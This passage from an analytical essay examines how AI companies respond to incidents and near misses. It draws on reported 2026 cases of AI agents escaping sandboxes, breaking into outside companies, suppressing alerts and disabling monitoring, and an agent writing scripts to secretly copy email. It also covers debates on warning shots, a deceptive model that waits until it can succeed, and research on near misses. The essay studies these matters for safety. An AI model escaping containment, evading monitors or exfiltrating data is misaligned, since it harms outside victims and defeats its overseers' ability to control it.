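Companies clearly sacrificed more in response to these failures than to embarrassing ones, as the rational-tolerance view predicts. But the harm to outsiders and the danger to the companies grew together, so it is hard to know which the companies were responding to. The agents took over some of OpenAI's own computers, and one victim had gone to the police. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards both because of the break-in and to prepare for Astra's hacking abilities. It would probably have made some of these changes without the break-in.

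The best evidence that a company acted only out of care for outsiders is Anthropic's search for victims who had not complained. OpenAI's handling of the Australian case is less encouraging, given Kwon's apology.

### What does the September incident count against?

People who doubt that companies learn can point out that OpenAI's agent got out in September, two months after the worst incident of its kind, despite a pause and a good deal of spending. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false, yet the agent ran for two and a half hours. The 30 minutes start when staff receive the alert, so they may have followed the rule if the alert came late.

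A recurrence is weak evidence that nothing improved, though, when a company runs agents in enormous numbers. Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006. Suppose that a company cut that rate to a tenth and then did as many runs again. If the runs were independent, it would expect 0.6 more affected runs, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−0.6) = 45%.

Even if the company cut its incident rate tenfold, it would still have a nearly even chance of another incident. To get that chance down to 1%, it would have to cut the original rate about 600-fold.

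The September incident was also much smaller than July's. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before OpenAI's alarm led to an investigation, and they had broken into several companies. The September agent ran for about a hundredth of that time and got only as far as someone else's chatbot. OpenAI had become far better at noticing such incidents, though it had not learned to prevent them.

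The incident is still stronger evidence about OpenAI's abilities than any of Grok's repeated failures is about xAI's, because it happened despite a serious effort to prevent it. It suggests OpenAI did not know how to stop such an escape.

OpenAI then took its frontier training off the live internet altogether, which complicates that conclusion. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for OpenAI's agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this is a stock of saved web pages that the agents can use without touching real sites. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for most tests. If so, it could have closed this route in August by building the offline version sooner. The September escape shows that OpenAI couldn't make a partly connected environment safe, and that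 until then it had been unwilling to disconnect it.

### October and November

OpenAI restarted training on October 1 and announced this on October 23. During the pause, it had used teams of its own agents to attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, and says the agents found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors. This was an improvement on July, when the company discovered weaknesses only after agents had begun exploiting them.

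Outsiders have confirmed only part of it. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, reported on October 22 that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Earlier that month, OpenAI itself had reported that agents its staff were using could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

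On November 18, OpenAI disclosed a near miss from a few weeks earlier. An agent whose working context had been cleared wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure why, but thinks the behaviour may have come from training models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read. If that is right, a remedy for one danger helped cause another, and studying the July incident would not have revealed this.

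Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI. The state says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the state's claim that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth first. These are allegations, but OpenAI's own dates support part of them. The company resumed testing in July, within days of a security incident that it had not fully understood.

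OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. That is a fair point about the agents' behaviour, which no company seems able to prevent, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's own decision to leave the monitors off.

OpenAI's strongest measure was to cut its models off from the internet during training. This made training safer, but no amount of money would let the company do the same for the agents it sells, which are useful largely because they can browse websites, use software and send messages. OpenAI acknowledges that once people are using a model, it has to depend more on the model's alignment and on controls around it.

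## Would a company recognise a high-stakes failure in the making?

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents getting online and leaving messages for one another, but OpenAI let similar work continue. It paused its training only after its agents had attacked another company. A company can take more care over grave dangers only if it can recognise them, preferably before anyone is harmed. Some writers on AI doubt that companies can, and experiments on near misses partly support them.

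### What counts as a warning shot?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often say they will worry once there has been a warning shot, such as a chatbot that tries to deceive someone but does no real harm. Because nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company can easily fix. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that in practice people count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them that AI is dangerous, and calls this a "viciously circular definition".

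He expects early signs of danger to look clumsy or even adorable, because a weak AI will lie badly and make threats it can't carry out. Adults can safely laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, because they know from experience that nearly all children grow up to be decent people. Nobody has comparable experience with the successors of a threatening chatbot.

Branwen's main example is Bing's Sydney persona, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and set them to music. Branwen thinks Microsoft's patches never fixed anything fundamental. About a year and a half later, people reported similar personas in newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, but by then this was hardly news. He thinks the models may have learned the persona from web pages about Sydney in their training data.

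People could escape Branwen's circle by saying beforehand exactly what would change their minds. Some people came close to this around 2010. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Researchers have since seen AIs do both in laboratory tests, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response as "a collective shrug".

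That description no longer fits OpenAI, which gave up weeks of training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But those agents had already harmed an outside company, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would have reacted as strongly to a harmless warning sign, and its response to the messages in May suggests that it wouldn't have.

### Old news and other explanations

Yudkowsky and Soares think the muted response is partly due to how the signs have appeared. The AIs tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, in artificial tests, and may have been playing a role. They expect each slightly more determined or competent attempt to seem familiar, until one succeeds and it is too late to respond.

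They also argue that harm doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so a company that judges danger by the damage so far might see very little danger until the damage is total. Developers also have reasons to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts are unlikely ever to agree on what a single observation means.

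OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against the idea that a company takes each warning sign less seriously than the last. The September escape did far less harm than the July attack, but OpenAI still paused its frontier training. If the July attack had made escapes seem ordinary, we would expect a weaker reaction. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was under close public scrutiny at the time.

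A survivable disaster might also teach people the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter model.

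Either response could be sensible after that particular disaster without reducing the danger from superintelligence. Companies have attributed some of the 2026 break-ins to ordinary faults, such as a badly configured test. They may be right, but a configuration error doesn't explain why an agent took advantage of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a disaster could also prompt a severe response against something that didn't cause it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster the same way. The effect of a warning would then depend heavily on who had a plan ready.

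### Weak and strong warning shots

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the company's old safety policy, wrote a post on how AI might surpass people. People discussing it distinguished weak warning shots from strong ones. In a weak one, an AI does obvious harm through a fault such as deception but doesn't try to take over the world, while in a strong one it tries and fails. Hubinger didn't count deception found in a laboratory because he thought a warning shot had to involve a model in real use, but another participant was willing to include it.

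That participant estimated how likely each kind was. He assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps, and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs were doing much of society's work and could cause damage on that scale.

| Kind of warning shot | An example he gave | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation and trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its user would disapprove | 95% |
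| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides its plans from everyone | 60% |
| Strong | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These are guesses, and he chose the last number mainly because he found the event unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Hubinger expected by default that deception would produce no warning shot, because a model with the goal of taking over would wait until it could succeed. Others reply that companies retrain and replace their models so often that a model may not be able to wait. A model with uneven abilities might also misjudge its chances and try too early.

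The participants also disagreed about how people would respond. One thought weak warning shots would make institutions only moderately more cautious. The one who gave the estimates expected a major increase, at least if people weren't already very careful. The Hugging Face attack fits the second row of his table best, since the same act by a person would probably be a crime. But neither had said beforehand how much caution would count as "major", so both could claim that OpenAI's pauses proved them right. Branwen's complaint about warning shots therefore applies to responses too.

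### Lucky escapes

Branwen points out that people interpret the near misses of the Cold War in opposite ways. Some see the times commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack as evidence of terrible danger. Others say that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War, so the danger can't have been so great. Psychologists have tested which interpretation people tend to prefer.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the failed manager differed significantly. The NASA participants made this mistake too, so experience with dangerous projects did not prevent it.

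Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants planned operations day by day in a computer exercise that included estimates of damage to a vehicle's wheels. In one experiment, two groups received the same data about failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option because they felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. If AI companies are similar, staff could grow more relaxed while the company's official risk estimate stayed the same.

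A near miss can be reassuring if it shows that a safeguard works. But if only luck prevented the harm, it should usually increase concern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks a fault is equally likely to occur in 1% of tests or in 20%, and that the fault does harm half the time. The company should then expect harm in about 5.3% of tests. If the fault occurs in the next test but happens to do no harm, the higher rate becomes much more likely, and the company should expect harm in about 9.5% of future tests.

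Now the fault occurs in a test, and luck prevents any harm. This would happen with probability 0.5% if the fault were rare and 10% if it were common, so the chance that it is common rises from 50% to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005) = 95%.

If the company noticed the fault, it should raise its estimate and expect harm in 9.5% of tests. But if it records only that the test did no harm, it will lower its estimate slightly, to 5.0%.

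People can learn to read near misses as warnings. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) described near misses involving hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, but more precautions after those they saw as disasters that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind resilient and the second vulnerable, and thinks the difference depends more on how dangerous the event feels than on how likely people think it is.

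Safety training doesn't reliably lead people to see near misses as warnings. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, suggests that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing them that way. But Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reported that professional risk experts, like the public, took less care over floods and hurricanes after a near miss. An AI company therefore can't assume that its safety staff will see the danger just because that is their job.

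Alarm about a near miss also fades with time. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, found that people gradually came to see a failed attack as having been further from success, which partly explained why they worried less about similar attacks. Their worry about terrorism in general faded more slowly. A company that waits until an incident is less upsetting to decide what to change may no longer want to change much.

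Evidence from one pair of hurricanes goes against the worry of some people in AI safety that too many alarms will make the public stop listening. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this false alarm played only a minor role when people decided whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year.

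### When do near misses lead to learning?

Airlines are a better comparison for AI companies than students in an experiment, because they are organisations with money and lives at stake. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. It compared each airline mainly with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines couldn't explain the results. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after other near misses.

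According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near misses that fell into a recognised category and were of a kind known to have caused accidents before. Fires on board and ice on the wings met both conditions. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reported that aircraft rolling along the runway when they should have been standing still did not get the same attention. Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, so AI companies could easily do worse.

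On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, too steeply and too fast. It went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used such steep approaches before without trouble, and Madsen and colleagues call this a clear case of the normalisation of deviance. Investigators thought the accident probably wouldn't have happened on a longer runway, so each earlier success had depended partly on having enough runway left.

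Even precise counts of near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 times when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Madsen and colleagues ask whether this means Atlanta was dangerous or its staff were good at keeping aircraft close together. Georgetown University says near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. But its own figures show a lower rate at Atlanta, with 8.3 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with 9.3 at Minneapolis. The rate at Memphis was 30 per 100,000, although this was based on only five events. AI companies could make the same mistake if they counted incidents without counting runs.

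The airlines learned mainly from dangers they already recognised, and what happened at OpenAI in 2026 fits that pattern. Its leaders responded to an overloaded internal service, which was a familiar problem, but not to the agents' messages, which were new. An AI company may therefore be most likely to miss signs of dangers that nobody has met before, including those that matter most to the no-retries argument.

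Evidence from NASA is more encouraging for the rational-tolerance view. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of the agency's anomaly records from 1989 to 2010. People recognised near misses more often when NASA stressed a project's importance and when its leaders emphasised safety more relative to other goals, such as efficiency. We can't tell from the records alone whether the emphasis caused the recognition, since important projects may also get closer inspection.

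In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) report three studies with business students and NASA managers. Both groups judged near misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability, the project's importance or caution about risk.

High stakes can therefore help people notice danger, but only if someone tells them the stakes are high. AI companies already tell their staff that the work is important. It is harder for their leaders to put safety ahead of speed when rivals are close behind, and that message could encourage staff to hurry.

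### Learning without being persuaded

Engineers can learn from an accident even if it persuades nobody that AI is dangerous. Airlines improved after other airlines' accidents without deciding whether flying was too dangerous to continue. Similarly, a record of what an agent did during a break-in lets a company test new monitors against a real case, as OpenAI did after July, and engineers can use the results even if they think superintelligence is a fantasy.

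Near misses may even be better to learn from than disasters. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) warns that disputes over who must pay for an accident can obscure its causes. A company that has harmed nobody has less reason to be guarded, though it is also under less pressure to investigate. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing in November that an agent had written scripts to copy email but never ran them. It could have treated this as a success because no email left the system.

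Detailed cases help most with dangers that resemble past ones. They are a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want companies to stop before a disaster they could not study afterwards.

Companies can also act before anyone has proof. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it "cannot rule out" a critical danger, and Anthropic had earlier made doubt a trigger for stricter safeguards. A rule like this avoids Branwen's circle because the company acts whenever it can't show that the model is safe enough, without waiting for an event that convinces everyone.

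How much doubt should justify a pause depends on the costs of the pause and the failure. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a failure that would cost $1 trillion. The pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of that failure is above 0.1%. A company that waits until it thinks failure is more likely than not is using a threshold 500 times as high.

However, a company that paused whenever the chance of failure was 0.1% would pause unnecessarily 999 times in 1,000. Every pause would be sensible, but there would be a 98% chance that none of the first 20 prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that staff would start to feel safe long before the 20th pause, and competitors would gain ground during each one. A rule to pause when in doubt therefore works best when people have agreed on it beforehand and can't easily drop it after a run of false alarms.

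### What to watch for in advance

Somebody has to define in advance which small failures count as signs of a large one. CNA, an American research organisation that works mostly for the armed forces, recommends in *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) that everyone agree on categories of events and that organisations prioritise near misses by how severe the outcome could have been. Under this approach, an agent that reaches a hospital's computers and does nothing would matter more than a chatbot that insults a thousand people.

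An AI company's list might include these events, whether or not any harm follows:

- An agent reaches a system that its operators meant to keep it out of.
- An agent hides its actions or interferes with monitoring.
- A model recognises that its target is real and attacks it anyway.
- A change goes live without a check that the company requires.
- A failure returns after a fix that the company expected to work.

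Each of these shows that a barrier has failed or that a model would cross one, and the same weakness could contribute to a much worse incident. xAI's unapproved edits to Grok would count, but a rude answer a user coaxed from a chatbot usually would not. OpenAI's observations in May would have counted, and they came before its agents harmed anyone.

The company would also have to choose its response in advance, such as stopping the run until someone outside the project has found the cause. CNA recommends giving people direct channels for reporting near misses to commanding officers. With a similar channel at OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July overload might have learned about the messages one of their teams had seen in May.

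None of this helps if a company doesn't see the event. Without better monitoring, a list of warning signs would not have helped OpenAI discover its agents' access to the Medicare portal any sooner. A company also needs to record how many runs it monitored, so that it can tell a rise in danger from a rise in use.

A model that deliberately behaved well until it could win would show none of the listed signs that depend on its behaviour. A company would therefore have to monitor what a model could do undetected as well as what it does. The gap that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring was a danger sign whether or not any agent had used it, because a deceptive model could have used it to avoid detection.
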